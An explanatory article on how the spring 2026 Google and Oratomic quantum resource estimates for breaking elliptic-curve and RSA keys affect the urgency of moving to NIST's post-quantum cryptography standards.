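# How urgent the move to post-quantum cryptography became after the Google and Oratomic papers of spring 2026

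## What a quantum computer would break, and what replaces it

Public-key cryptography lets two strangers agree on a secret, or check each other's signatures, without having shared a key beforehand. The two most widely used kinds are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC). Both depend on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard for an ordinary computer to reverse, though a large enough quantum computer could reverse them.

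No such computer exists yet, but at the end of March 2026 two papers sharply lowered the estimate of how large one would need to be. The Google paper is Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues' *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026). The Oratomic paper came from a Californian start-up of that name working with Caltech and Berkeley. Standards bodies had by then spent a decade preparing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography (PQC). These are public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. The papers cast doubt on how long the world has to install them.

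According to Babbush and colleagues, elliptic-curve cryptography alone secures web traffic, encrypted messaging, electronic passports, passwordless logins and administrators' access to cloud servers. It also lets a phone or a car check that a software update comes from its maker.

### One visit to a website

Most web traffic uses a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security). When someone opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server need to share a secret key, even though an eavesdropper may see every message they send. They get one through key exchange, which official texts call "key establishment". The browser and the server each pick a random secret number, compute a public value from it and send that value to the other. Each then combines its own secret number with the other's public value, and both get the same result. The eavesdropper sees the two public values but neither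 secret number. The most common method in TLS 1.3, the current version, is an elliptic-curve exchange called X25519, according to *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)*, technical documentation from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites.

Key exchange alone does not prove the server's identity, so the browser could be sharing a secret with an impostor. To authenticate itself, the server sends a certificate, which binds the site's name to a public key and carries the digital signature of a certificate authority, an organisation whose signatures browsers accept. The server also signs the messages of this connection with the private key that matches the public key in the certificate. A signature can be made only with the private key but checked with the public key, so the browser can verify both signatures without holding any secret of its own.

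The browser and server then derive keys from their shared secret, and a symmetric cipher such as AES or ChaCha20 uses those keys to encrypt the pages, passwords and payments. "Symmetric" means that the same key encrypts and decrypts.

The two public-key steps use separate keys. A certificate's key stays in service for a long time, while a key-exchange secret is usually used for one connection and then discarded. The draft of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who steals the long-term key therefore still cannot read earlier connections, a property called forward secrecy.

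An attacker who could calculate a secret from its public value could defeat these protections. They could recover the shared secret from the key exchange and read everything the two sides sent, or recover the site's private key from its certificate and pose as the bank.

### Two hard problems and one algorithm

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes when their product has the usual length of 2,048 bits (RSA-2048). Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding them together. A computer can add a fixed starting point to itself an enormous, secret number of times and publish the point it reaches. Recovering the secret number from those two points is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Elliptic-curve cryptography commonly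 uses 256-bit numbers (ECC-256), and P-256 is one widely used curve of that size. According to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, classical computers might need billions of years to solve such problems.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems efficiently, meaning that the work grows at a moderate pace as the key gets longer. With the best published classical methods, the work grows much faster. Longer keys are therefore not a practical defence against a quantum computer. Banerjee, Reddy.K and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers*, a guide from the body that writes the internet's protocols, note that an RSA key would have to be many gigabytes long to resist the attack. Shor's algorithm also breaks the older Diffie-Hellman exchange, which uses a discrete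 logarithm without the elliptic curve.

Elliptic-curve cryptography is newer than RSA but easier for a quantum computer to break. Engineers came to prefer it because its keys are almost ten times smaller at a similar level of security against conventional computers, but a smaller key also takes a smaller quantum computer to break. This is why the Google paper concentrates on ECC-256.

Quantum computers threaten symmetric ciphers much less than public-key cryptography. Shor's algorithm exploits the mathematical structure that ties a public key to its private key, and a cipher such as AES has no comparable structure. An attacker would have to search for the key, which a quantum computer could do faster with Grover's algorithm. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and Grover's algorithm would find the right one in roughly 2^64 steps, but those steps have to run one after another. A large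 group of ordinary computers can perform 2^64 ordinary operations by dividing the work. Quantum computers running Grover's algorithm gain much less from working side by side, since 2^c of them would reduce the time only to about 2^((128−c)/2) steps. By the arithmetic in Banerjee and colleagues' guide, 256 machines would finish just 16 times sooner than one, and 1,024 machines 32 times sooner. The physicist Christof Zalka showed that no quantum algorithm can do significantly better at this type of search.

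Experts generally expect AES with 128-bit keys to remain secure in practice against quantum computers. Banerjee and colleagues reject the common belief that quantum computers will force everyone to double the length of symmetric keys. The French cybersecurity agency and the US National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless recommend 256-bit keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal government's cryptographic standards, sees no need to replace AES. Regenscheid (2026), a NIST official, states in slides that approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security keep their approval. The replacement work therefore concerns key exchange and signatures.

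### Why the machine has to be so large

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a combination of the two, and a quantum algorithm manipulates these combinations across many qubits until the wrong answers largely cancel out. Engineers build qubits from superconducting circuits, single atoms, ions or light, all of which are prone to error. The Google paper assumes hardware on which about one operation in a thousand goes wrong, and its calculation needs tens of millions of one particularly demanding kind of step. Without a way to correct them, errors would ruin the computation almost at once.

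Engineers compensate for noisy hardware with error correction, which spreads the information in one qubit across many so that a fault in any of them can be found and repaired. A physical qubit is a single piece of hardware, and a logical qubit is a reliable unit built from many physical ones. Algorithms such as Shor's run on logical qubits.

The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on the method. The best-known scheme, the surface code, arranges physical qubits in a grid where each interacts only with its neighbours. A bigger grid reduces errors but uses more qubits, typically a few hundred to a few thousand for each logical one, according to Physics World. Google's calculation needs about 1,200 logical qubits and just under half a million physical ones, or about 400 for each logical qubit. Newer schemes called quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes let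 distant qubits interact. They typically need about ten physical qubits per logical one, and some recent designs need only two. These codes are well suited to machines that use single atoms as qubits, because the atoms can be moved. Oratomic based its much smaller machine on qLDPC codes.

Google's current processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits. A quantum computer's qubit count means little unless the kind of qubit is given, and even then it doesn't show the machine's error rate or speed.

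A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) is one with enough logical qubits to break RSA or elliptic-curve keys within a practical time. The time limit matters because a computer that needed a century for each key would threaten very few people. Q-Day is the day a CRQC first exists, whether or not the public hears about it.

### The replacements

NIST called for post-quantum designs in 2016, and cryptographers from many countries spent the following years attacking each other's proposals. NIST (2024) published the first three finished standards on 13 August 2024. It has selected two more algorithms but has not finished the standards for them.

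| Algorithm | Purpose | Mathematical basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM (FIPS 203) | Key exchange | Structured lattices | Finished August 2024 |
| ML-DSA (FIPS 204) | Signatures | Structured lattices | Finished August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) | Signatures | Hash functions | Finished August 2024 |
| FN-DSA (FIPS 206) | Signatures | Structured lattices | In development; no public draft as of August 2026 |
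| HQC | Key exchange | Error-correcting codes | Selected March 2025; in development as of October 2026 |

ML-KEM replaces key exchanges like X25519, though it works a little differently. One side sends a public key, the other uses it to encrypt a fresh random secret, and only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Both sides then have a shared secret for the symmetric cipher, as before. ML-DSA replaces RSA and elliptic-curve signatures.

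A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and a typical lattice problem is to find the grid point closest to a given position. Anyone can do this by eye on a sheet of paper, but in hundreds of dimensions, at the key sizes in use, no published method can do it in a practical time on a classical or quantum computer.

The lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA are structured, meaning that they follow a repeating pattern, which keeps keys short and calculations quick. The keys are still longer than P-256 or RSA keys. In Regenscheid's comparison, a P-256 public key takes up 64 bytes, an RSA key of similar strength 384, and the key for the smallest version of ML-DSA 1,312. Each ML-DSA signature adds another 2,420 bytes. The extra data makes little difference to key exchange on a modern network, but signatures are more of a problem because a single connection can carry several.

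Both main standards also rely on the same branch of mathematics, which has long been a concern. That concern grew somewhat in November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks part of this mathematics, though it is impractical at real key sizes. SLH-DSA exists partly to avoid this dependence. Its security comes from hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Quantum computers pose little threat to hash functions or symmetric ciphers. However, SLH-DSA signatures are larger, at 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, compared with at most 4,627 for ML-DSA. NIST has also approved two older hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, but the signer has to keep track of a large stock of one-time keys and never use one twice. That is manageable for a manufacturer signing software updates, but NIST does not intend the schemes for general use.

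FN-DSA, which is based on a design called Falcon, is badly behind schedule. In March 2025 NIST expected to release a draft "shortly". That September the NIST mathematician Perlner told a conference in *FIPS 206 Status Update* that the draft was "basically written, awaiting approval". In August 2026 the software company wolfSSL was still waiting for a public version, according to its *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*. FN-DSA would be another lattice scheme, so it would add little mathematical variety.

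The delay to HQC matters more, because ML-KEM has no finished alternative. NIST chose HQC on 11 March 2025 as a fallback built on different mathematics, and expected a draft in about a year and a final standard in about two. The small news site Bureaucracy Times reports in *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) that the final transition report, which Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) completed in October, still lists HQC as under development and mentions no plans for any other backup. Organisations that want to follow a US standard for post-quantum key exchange therefore have only ML-KEM for now.

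### Attacks that can wait and attacks that cannot

A CRQC would use the same algorithm to break key exchange and signatures, but the two do not become unsafe at the same time. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted connection today, including its public values, and decrypt it once a CRQC exists. This is called "harvest now, decrypt later". Forward secrecy does not prevent it, because the CRQC would recompute the secret that the browser and server deleted. The bank and its customer cannot protect a connection after it has been recorded, because a better algorithm protects only connections made after its introduction.

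Authentication has no such backlog. Moody and colleagues wrote in their 2024 draft that it remains secure as long as the algorithms and keys are secure when the check takes place. An attacker with a CRQC built in 2035 could not impersonate a website during a visit made in 2026. To forge a signature, the attacker needs a working machine at the time of the attack and a victim whose browser or device still accepts the old kind of signature. Defenders can therefore wait longer, provided they switch off the old signatures before Q-Day. Browsers can do this through a software update, but some devices leave the factory with a signature check that nobody can change later, so their manufacturers have to choose the kind of signature by the time they build them.

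## What the Google and Oratomic papers claim

In two papers from March 2026, separate teams worked out how large a quantum computer would have to be to break ECC-256. Google's researchers calculated that a computer made of superconducting circuits would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, running for about twenty minutes. Oratomic's paper, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), describes designs for a computer whose qubits are single atoms. The designs range from about 10,000 qubits running for almost three years to about 26,000 running for ten days.

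Both papers are resource estimates, meaning calculations of how many qubits, steps and days a quantum computation would need. Neither team built a quantum computer that could run the computation. The papers appeared within about a day of each other, and much of the coverage, such as Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026), treated them together.

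The Oratomic estimate also draws on Google's. A quantum computer runs Shor's algorithm as a circuit, a long sequence of elementary operations. Google's main contribution is a smaller circuit for ECC-256. Cain and colleagues added a form of error correction that would let far fewer qubits run it, but they used Google's published totals for the circuit in their own ECC-256 figures. Their estimate is therefore not an independent check on Google's. If Google's circuit were larger than reported, Oratomic's machine would have to be larger or slower than estimated.

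### Google: half a million qubits and about twenty minutes

Researchers measure a circuit by how many logical qubits it needs and how many Toffoli gates it contains. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. These gates are demanding to run on an error-corrected machine, so researchers count them to measure how much work a circuit requires. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Google's announcement of the paper, Babbush and Neven (2026) describe Toffoli gates as the main driver of running time for many algorithms.

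Babbush and colleagues at Google have two versions of their circuit. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Earlier designs had a much harsher trade-off between qubits and gates. One by Chevignard and colleagues used only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, which would take far too long to run. Another, which Litinski published in 2023, cut the gates to about 200 million but needed more than twice as many logical qubits. Measured by qubits multiplied by gates, a rough gauge of total effort, Google's circuits are about ten times better than the best earlier ones.

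Litinski had estimated that the machine would need about 9 million physical qubits. Google's figure of under 500,000 is nearly twenty times smaller, though the comparison is not exact because Litinski had a light-based computer in mind. Google assumes a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected to four neighbours. Its researchers describe this design and the assumed error rate as a scaled-up version of processors they have already demonstrated.

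The running time depends mostly on how fast the control electronics can react to a measurement. Babbush and colleagues assume a reaction time of 10 microseconds and add 50% for overhead, giving 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate. At that rate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23. The nine minutes quoted in many reports assumes that the attacker has already done half of the calculation, which is possible because that half depends only on the curve. Once a public key appeared, the rest would take about 9 or 12 minutes, depending on the gate count.

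The published estimates are for secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Babbush and colleagues expect similar curves to take about as long to break, and Cain and colleagues apply their estimate to P-256 as well.

Google's researchers write that more ambitious hardware and denser error correction could reduce the count from half a million superconducting qubits to around 100,000. Each qubit would then need connections to seven others, some of them far away on the chip, and nobody had demonstrated that in a superconducting device. The researchers consider the larger machine, a plain grid, better understood and probably easier to build.

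### Fast-clock and slow-clock machines

An error-corrected quantum computer repeatedly checks its qubits for faults, and the speed of these checks limits the speed of the calculation. A round of checks takes about a microsecond in superconducting circuits. Operations on single atoms are slower, and Andersen and Greplova (2026), in *Expert commentary*, an article for the Dutch quantum research institute QuTech, put a typical round at one millisecond, a thousand times as long.

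Babbush and colleagues call superconducting, silicon and light-based machines "fast-clock", and machines that use neutral atoms or trapped ions "slow-clock". A fast-clock CRQC could recover a key within minutes, while the transaction that depends on it is still going through. This speed matters most for cryptocurrencies. A slow-clock CRQC would be limited to keys that stay exposed for days or longer, or to traffic already recorded. At ten days per key, it could break about three dozen a year, so its owner would have to choose targets carefully.

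A slow-clock machine could make up for its lower speed, but it would need many more qubits. Toffoli gates use up specially prepared quantum states. To supply these states at the nine-minute pace, a fast-clock machine would have to set aside about 25,000 of its half million physical qubits, while a slow-clock machine would need about 2.5 million for this task alone. Babbush and colleagues concede that a better way of preparing the states could change this comparison. They advise planning for both a fast and a slow first CRQC.

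### Oratomic: few qubits or few days, but not both

Oratomic's designs trade size against time. The table combines figures from the paper with some that its authors gave in reply to a critic.

| Key to break | Design | Physical qubits | Time for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC-256 | Smallest | 9,739 | Just under 3 years |
| ECC-256 | Balanced | 11,961 | About 264 days |
| ECC-256 | Fast | About 19,000 | About 52 days |
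| ECC-256 | Fastest | About 26,000 | About 10 days |
| RSA-2048 | Smallest | 11,033 | About 117 years |
| RSA-2048 | Fastest | About 102,000 | About 97 days |

Andersen and Greplova pointed out in early April that a machine with 10,000 qubits, the number in the Oratomic paper's title, would need almost three years to break a single ECC-256 key and about a century to break RSA-2048. It would also have to keep running all that time, replacing atoms as they escaped. Many people had taken the title to mean that 10,000 qubits could break today's encryption quickly. Google's estimate of minutes is for a machine with around fifty times as many qubits, of a different kind, and neither paper describes a 10,000-qubit machine that could break a key in minutes.

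The designs are small because atoms can move, which makes them well suited to qLDPC codes, which link distant qubits. Oratomic's machine holds the atoms with tightly focused laser beams called optical tweezers, and moving a beam can bring an atom next to any other. According to Caltech, each physical qubit can then take part in many logical qubits instead of just one.

The largest memory in the paper stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms, or fewer than four atoms per logical qubit. Including the atoms that check for errors brings this to about five, the number Caltech gives. Movable atoms also save space because the machine can rearrange one set of spare atoms for each of the many different measurements the calculation requires. A chip with fixed wiring would need separate hardware for each measurement.

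This density makes the computer slow. Logical qubits that share the same atoms are hard to operate on individually, so the two smallest designs move a few logical qubits at a time into a separate processing zone. The machine performs operations there one after another, then returns the qubits to memory. The larger designs use their extra atoms to perform many operations at once.

### What Oratomic assumed and what experiments had shown

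Cain and colleagues state their assumptions openly, and they also describe what laboratories had achieved by March 2026.

| Assumption | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 to 26,000 atoms compute together (102,000 for the fastest RSA-2048 design) | 6,100 atoms trapped, without computing; error-corrected processing on up to 500 |
| About 0.1% of operations go wrong | Accurate two-qubit operations on regions of a few hundred atoms |
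| A round of error checks takes 1 millisecond | Several milliseconds, in a smaller system |
| The memory fails about once in 10 to 100 billion rounds | Simulations at higher error rates, with a curve fitted to the results |
| Fast designs only: up to 130 Toffoli gates at once for ECC-256, and 1,160 for RSA-2048 | Simulations of about ten parallel operations |

The 11,961-qubit design needs an error rate of about 0.07%, a little stricter than the round figure of 0.1%, to have a 90% chance of finishing an ECC-256 calculation. The failure rate of the memory is an extrapolation because failures that rare almost never occur in a simulation. The team simulated noisier qubits, for which failures are common enough to count, and extended the trend. They chose a cautious slope for the curve, but nobody had observed the codes working at the required level.

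The time Oratomic's machine spends on each Toffoli gate is also uncertain, because it depends on how Google's circuit is arranged, and Google has published only the totals. Cain and colleagues estimated the time from standard arithmetic routines that they expect to make up most of the computation.

Some of the designs are more credible than others. Maria Violaris of the company Oxford Quantum Circuits told Physics World that the smallest design mostly relies on things that have worked separately in leading laboratories, while the time-efficient one needs future innovation. The ten-day figure, the paper's most alarming, is therefore also its weakest. It depends on the untested parallel operations and on codes that the team had not yet published. Cain and colleagues call the estimates for the fast designs preliminary.

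Jeff Thompson, a physicist at Princeton, was more critical. He told TIME that many of the assumptions were "untested" and that it is "very easy" to shrink the machine by assuming better qubits (Ostrovsky, 2026, *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*). Thompson runs a competing company that builds atom-based computers. Oratomic has an interest too, since it was founded to build the kind of machine the paper describes.

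Others pointed to how much engineering remains. On NIST's public mailing list for post-quantum cryptography, Simon (2026) asked in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* whether anyone had independently reviewed Google's result. Marin Ivezic replied that the longest error-corrected calculation on any hardware had run to about 10,000 operations, whereas breaking RSA-2048 takes 6.5 billion. CyberScoop reported that Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called both papers good "precautionary" analysis but doubted that quantum computers had enough profitable near-term uses to carry the field beyond basic research.

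The harshest criticism appeared on SciRate, a website where researchers comment on new papers. The discussion thread *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10k reconfigurable atomic qubits* (ipnon, 2026) reproduces parts of the exchange. The critic wrote that the work "lacks a self-consistent and transparent accounting of resources" and accused it of sensationalism, citing a running time of 117 years. Four of the authors replied that this figure applied only to RSA-2048 on the smallest machine, while their main subject was ECC-256. They added that they had always reported qubits and time together for each design, and that a chart in the paper showed the whole trade-off.

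The body of the Oratomic paper does not combine the size of one design with the speed of another, but the critic has a point about the abstract. It gives the figure of 10,000 qubits without a running time, then says that 26,000 qubits could break P-256 in "just a few days". Someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the smaller machine is nearly as fast.

### How far earlier estimates had already fallen

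For years researchers used RSA-2048 as the main benchmark. In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå estimated that breaking one key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, a Google researcher who also worked on the 2026 paper, estimated that it would take under a million qubits and about a week. Both estimates assume similar superconducting hardware and the surface code, so the lower qubit count comes from better algorithms and error correction, and partly from accepting a longer running time.

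In February 2026 a group based in Sydney published an estimate that just under 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, called it serious work and thought the result entirely plausible, though he had not checked the details. The reduction depended on more demanding hardware. According to Babbush and colleagues, each qubit would need connections to ten others, and the error-correcting codes still lacked thorough simulations and an efficient way to work out which errors had occurred.

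The estimates of 20 million, one million, 100,000 and 10,000 qubits don't form a single trend, because the running times rise as the qubit counts fall. For RSA-2048, the times go from eight hours to a week, then to about a month, and finally to more than a century on Oratomic's smallest machine. The last two estimates also assume kinds of error correction and connections between qubits that the first two don't require.

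A fairer comparison assumes hardware of the same speed. With a one-millisecond cycle, the Sydney group had estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 1.1 million qubits and a year, while Cain and colleagues estimate about 102,000 qubits and 97 days. That is still a large improvement in a few weeks, though the newer estimate relies on the parallel operations that nobody has demonstrated at scale.

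Some cryptographers saw Google's result as a continuation of the same trend. In Simon's mailing-list thread, Marcel Tiepelt wrote that it was unsurprising after Gidney's 2025 estimate and that he suspected it used similar optimisations. Researchers had paid far more attention to RSA than to elliptic curves, so Babbush and colleagues suggest that the algorithms for attacking ECC may have more room for improvement.

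Researchers disagree on how much further the estimates will fall. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, considered further reductions almost certain. In the comments, he reasoned that a quantum computer needs at least enough qubits to write down the key, so the estimates could be at most about a hundred times too high. Gidney replied that this limit had already turned out not to hold for RSA. Cain and colleagues think that denser codes might halve the size of their smallest machine, but that much larger savings in qubits would probably need better algorithms and more accurate hardware. They see more room to reduce the running time, by at least another factor of ten.

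### What AI contributed to the Oratomic paper

The authors told Ostrovsky that AI had been "instrumental". Robert Huang, a co-author, said that their key methods had at first performed about a thousand times worse than the idea required. Huang then tried OpenEvolve, a free program that uses large language models such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to propose changes to code. It keeps the versions that score best and has the models change those further. According to Huang, the system tried thousands of ideas and combined earlier results in a new way. The team spent months checking what the program had found.

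Ostrovsky reported that the draft did not mention the use of AI in deriving its key results. The version dated 31 March mentions it only briefly, in an appendix that attributes four of the error-correcting codes to an "LLM-assisted heuristic computer search" and refers to a later paper for details. These four include the memory codes, which are the reason the machine can be so small. The circuits for breaking ECC-256 came from Google, and the paper does not attribute them to AI.

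Huang believes that without AI the team would have tried a few ideas and given up. That is hard to test, because the paper includes no comparison with a search by humans alone. John Preskill, another co-author and a pioneer of the field, said that humans still drove the research by asking the right questions and guiding the AI. The paper prints the codes, so other researchers can simulate them and test their performance regardless of how they were found.

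### The circuits that Google kept back

Google's researchers published their RSA circuits in full in 2019 and 2025, but this time they gave only the totals for their circuits. Babbush and colleagues argue that detailed instructions could help attackers, but that publishing nothing would also be dangerous, because people who overestimate how large a quantum computer an attack requires may delay replacing their cryptography. They compare their approach to responsible disclosure, the practice of reporting a software flaw to those who can fix it and publishing the details after a delay. Babbush and Neven say Google also contacted the US government.

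Nobody could check the team's numbers directly, so the team published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. They wrote a program that tests a secret circuit on about 9,000 random inputs and checks its answers and size. A separate tool then produced a short proof that the program had run successfully on a circuit the team possesses. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the circuit.

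The tested circuit performs only one step of Shor's algorithm, the addition of two points on the curve. The algorithm repeats this step many times, and these repetitions use most of the resources it needs, so the totals for the whole calculation follow fairly directly. The proof does not cover the estimates of half a million physical qubits and a running time of minutes. Those depend on assumptions about hardware, which other experts can examine as they would in any other paper.

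Ivezic wrote in the mailing-list thread that such a proof was arguably stronger than peer review for a claim of this type. About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits showed that Google's original verification software had bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presents a forged proof that the software accepted, for a circuit that seemed to be better than both of Google's and to need no Toffoli gates. The forgery exploited the bugs and contained no advance in quantum computing.

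Google repaired the program, and Trail of Bits found no reason to doubt the scientific claims. Until the repair, a valid proof did not by itself show that a circuit of the stated size existed, so readers were still relying on the reputation of Google's team. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs shift the need for trust from scientists to software and the people who write it. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the simulator and clear instructions for using it.

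Researchers disagreed about whether keeping the circuit secret was worthwhile. Aaronson had never seen anyone announce a new mathematical result in this way, and thought other groups might soon find the circuit now that they knew it existed. He had at first compared the secrecy to that of the physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and didn't publish the answer. Cryptographers and security experts rejected the comparison, saying that decades of experience favoured publication. Jeffrey Burdges wrote in the mailing-list thread that withholding the circuit gave no protection, because a well-funded attacker could always hire people to reproduce it.

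Trail of Bits took no position on Google's decision because its researchers had not seen the circuit either. But they pointed out that responsible disclosure normally ends with the release of the details, often 30 days after a fix becomes available, because defenders and other researchers learn from them. Babbush and colleagues note that the delay is often longer when a flaw is hard to fix, as they say it is in elliptic-curve cryptography.

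## When such a machine might exist

A resource estimate gives no date, because the date depends on how quickly engineers can build larger and more reliable hardware.

Needing fewer qubits brings the date forward, but how far depends on how fast hardware improves. Google's estimate of the qubits needed to break ECC-256 is nearly twenty times lower than Litinski's from 2023. If the number of usable qubits doubled every year, a twentyfold cut would save a little over four years, and if it doubled every two years, almost nine. If engineers got stuck at a few thousand qubits, the cut would save no time until they got past the obstacle. According to Physics World, Google's researchers warn against assuming gradual and predictable progress, because advances come when someone overcomes a barrier to scaling.

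Most of the visible progress so far has come from better calculations of how many qubits are needed. In 2019 the leading estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was 20 million qubits, and Sycamore, the processor behind Google's best-known experiment that year, had 53. By 2025 the estimate had fallen below one million, and Google's Willow had 105. The ratio of qubits needed to qubits available fell about fortyfold, with a factor of twenty from better calculations and a factor of two from extra qubits. Qubit counts don't measure quality, however, which is where the hardware improved most. Willow's qubits are accurate enough for error correction to help, and the original Sycamore's were not.

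### The argument for an early Q-Day

In *Cloudflare targets 2029 for full post-quantum security*, Cloudflare (2026) argues that breaking cryptography takes progress in hardware, error correction and algorithms, which can advance separately and whose gains multiply. If a better algorithm needs a tenth as many logical qubits, and a better error-correcting code needs a tenth as many physical qubits for each logical one, the machine needs a hundredth as many physical qubits. Several kinds of hardware are being developed, so the failure of one would not end the effort. Some of the progress may also be secret. Cloudflare concludes that Q-Day should now be expected much earlier than the usual estimates of 2035 or later, and that neutral-atom machines are in the lead.

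The gains multiply only in part, and nobody knows how to design a computer that combines the best published figures. Google's smaller circuit would help any machine that runs it, and Oratomic's estimate already includes it. Oratomic's error-correcting codes are harder to use on other machines because they rely on long-distance links, which a flat superconducting chip lacks. Harry Zhou, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Physics World that superconducting machines might adopt such codes too, but he was thinking of more than ten years. Oratomic also saved qubits by accepting a slower machine.

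The variety of hardware is a stronger reason to take the threat seriously. According to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), ion traps have the most accurate operations and flexible connections, but they are slow. Neutral-atom machines have many qubits but lower accuracy, which is improving. Cloudflare argues that anyone who dismisses the threat has to believe that every one of these approaches will stall, though it concedes that nobody has yet shown that any of them scales.

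Having five approaches to building such a machine raises the odds that one will succeed, but by less than if the obstacles they face were unrelated. Some obstacles are specific to one approach. Lost photons, for example, mainly affect light-based machines. But every approach depends on error correction holding up over millions of operations, and an unexpected problem there could affect them all.

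### Progress that nobody announces

Much of the concern about secrecy comes from Aaronson's December 2025 blog post, *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*. He predicted that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what it takes to break real cryptography, for fear of helping adversaries. He added that this point might already have passed, for all anyone knew. He again cited the physicists who kept their uranium calculation secret in 1940, and he called this the clearest public warning he could give about the urgency of moving to post-quantum cryptography.

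Aaronson had expected that estimates would at some point stop being published. Google withheld its circuits but still published its estimate, so Cloudflare went too far when it declared that this point had passed. The secrecy also didn't last long. In early April, Valsorda (2026) predicted in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that others would work out the circuit again before anyone had hardware to run it. In June 2026, independent researchers published a construction whose central step needs comparable resources, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Google's totals are now more credible because experts can examine a similar circuit without relying on the zero-knowledge proof.

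Secret hardware is harder to judge. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed experts on behalf of the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. Twenty-two of them answered a question about covert work by state laboratories, companies or criminals, according to a review of the same title by Ivezic (2026), a security consultant. A majority thought such work could shift the timeline by two years or more, and 27% thought by more than three. Their answers are guesses, since they presumably could not see the work.

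Much of the worry is about China. In CyberScoop's *Why is the timeline to quantum-proof everything constantly shrinking?*, Andrew McLaughlin of the software company SandboxAQ gave the reasons for concern as "hardware, math and China". Chinese state media reported in late 2025 that a 100-qubit machine called Huanyuan 1 had gone on sale, with a buyer in the Pakistani government. It has about as many qubits as Willow and is little evidence of what a secret programme might have. Possible covert work is a reason to put Q-Day somewhat earlier than public evidence alone suggests, but nobody has a sound way to calculate how much earlier.

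### Estimates published since April

Researchers kept publishing estimates after the Google and Oratomic papers. The most striking are in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026), which estimates that breaking the ECC-256 curve used by Bitcoin would take at most 30,000 physical qubits and one hour, and that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 qubits and just over three days.

The October design needs far fewer qubits than the machine in Google's March paper and far less time than the one in Oratomic's. It uses cat qubits, superconducting circuits that suppress one of the two main kinds of error in hardware, so that error correction can concentrate on the other. A cat qubit is therefore more capable than one of Willow's qubits, and comparing the design's qubit count directly with Willow's would be misleading. The low total depends on that suppression still working in a large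 machine. In one less favourable case, the paper's estimate for RSA-2048 doubles to about 45,000 qubits.

*Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026), a September paper on how to organise a large machine, gives only order-of-magnitude estimates. It estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 1,330 logical qubits and a billion Toffoli gates, and that breaking ECC-256 would take a similar number of qubits and about 100 million gates. The ECC-256 figures are close to Google's.

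### How far the hardware has to go

*Quantum Horizon* (2026), a June study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, puts the year's best machines at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones. By Google's estimate, the largest of these machines would still be 400 to 500 times too small, though the shortfall varies greatly with the measure used.

| To break ECC-256 | Nearest demonstration | Shortfall |
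|---|---|---|
| Just under 500,000 superconducting qubits (Google's design) | 105 on Willow | About 4,800 times |
| 9,739 atoms computing together (Oratomic's smallest design) | Up to 500 in error-corrected processing | About 20 times |
| The same number of atoms, trapped | 6,100, without computing | Less than 2 times |
| About 1,200 logical qubits | At most about 100 | At least 12 times |
| 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates in one calculation | About 10,000 error-corrected operations | At least 7,000 times |

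The length of the calculation is a much bigger problem for building a CRQC than the number of trapped atoms. News reports often used the atom count, which makes a CRQC look close. Toffoli gates are also harder to perform than the average operation in today's experiments, so the last row understates the shortfall.

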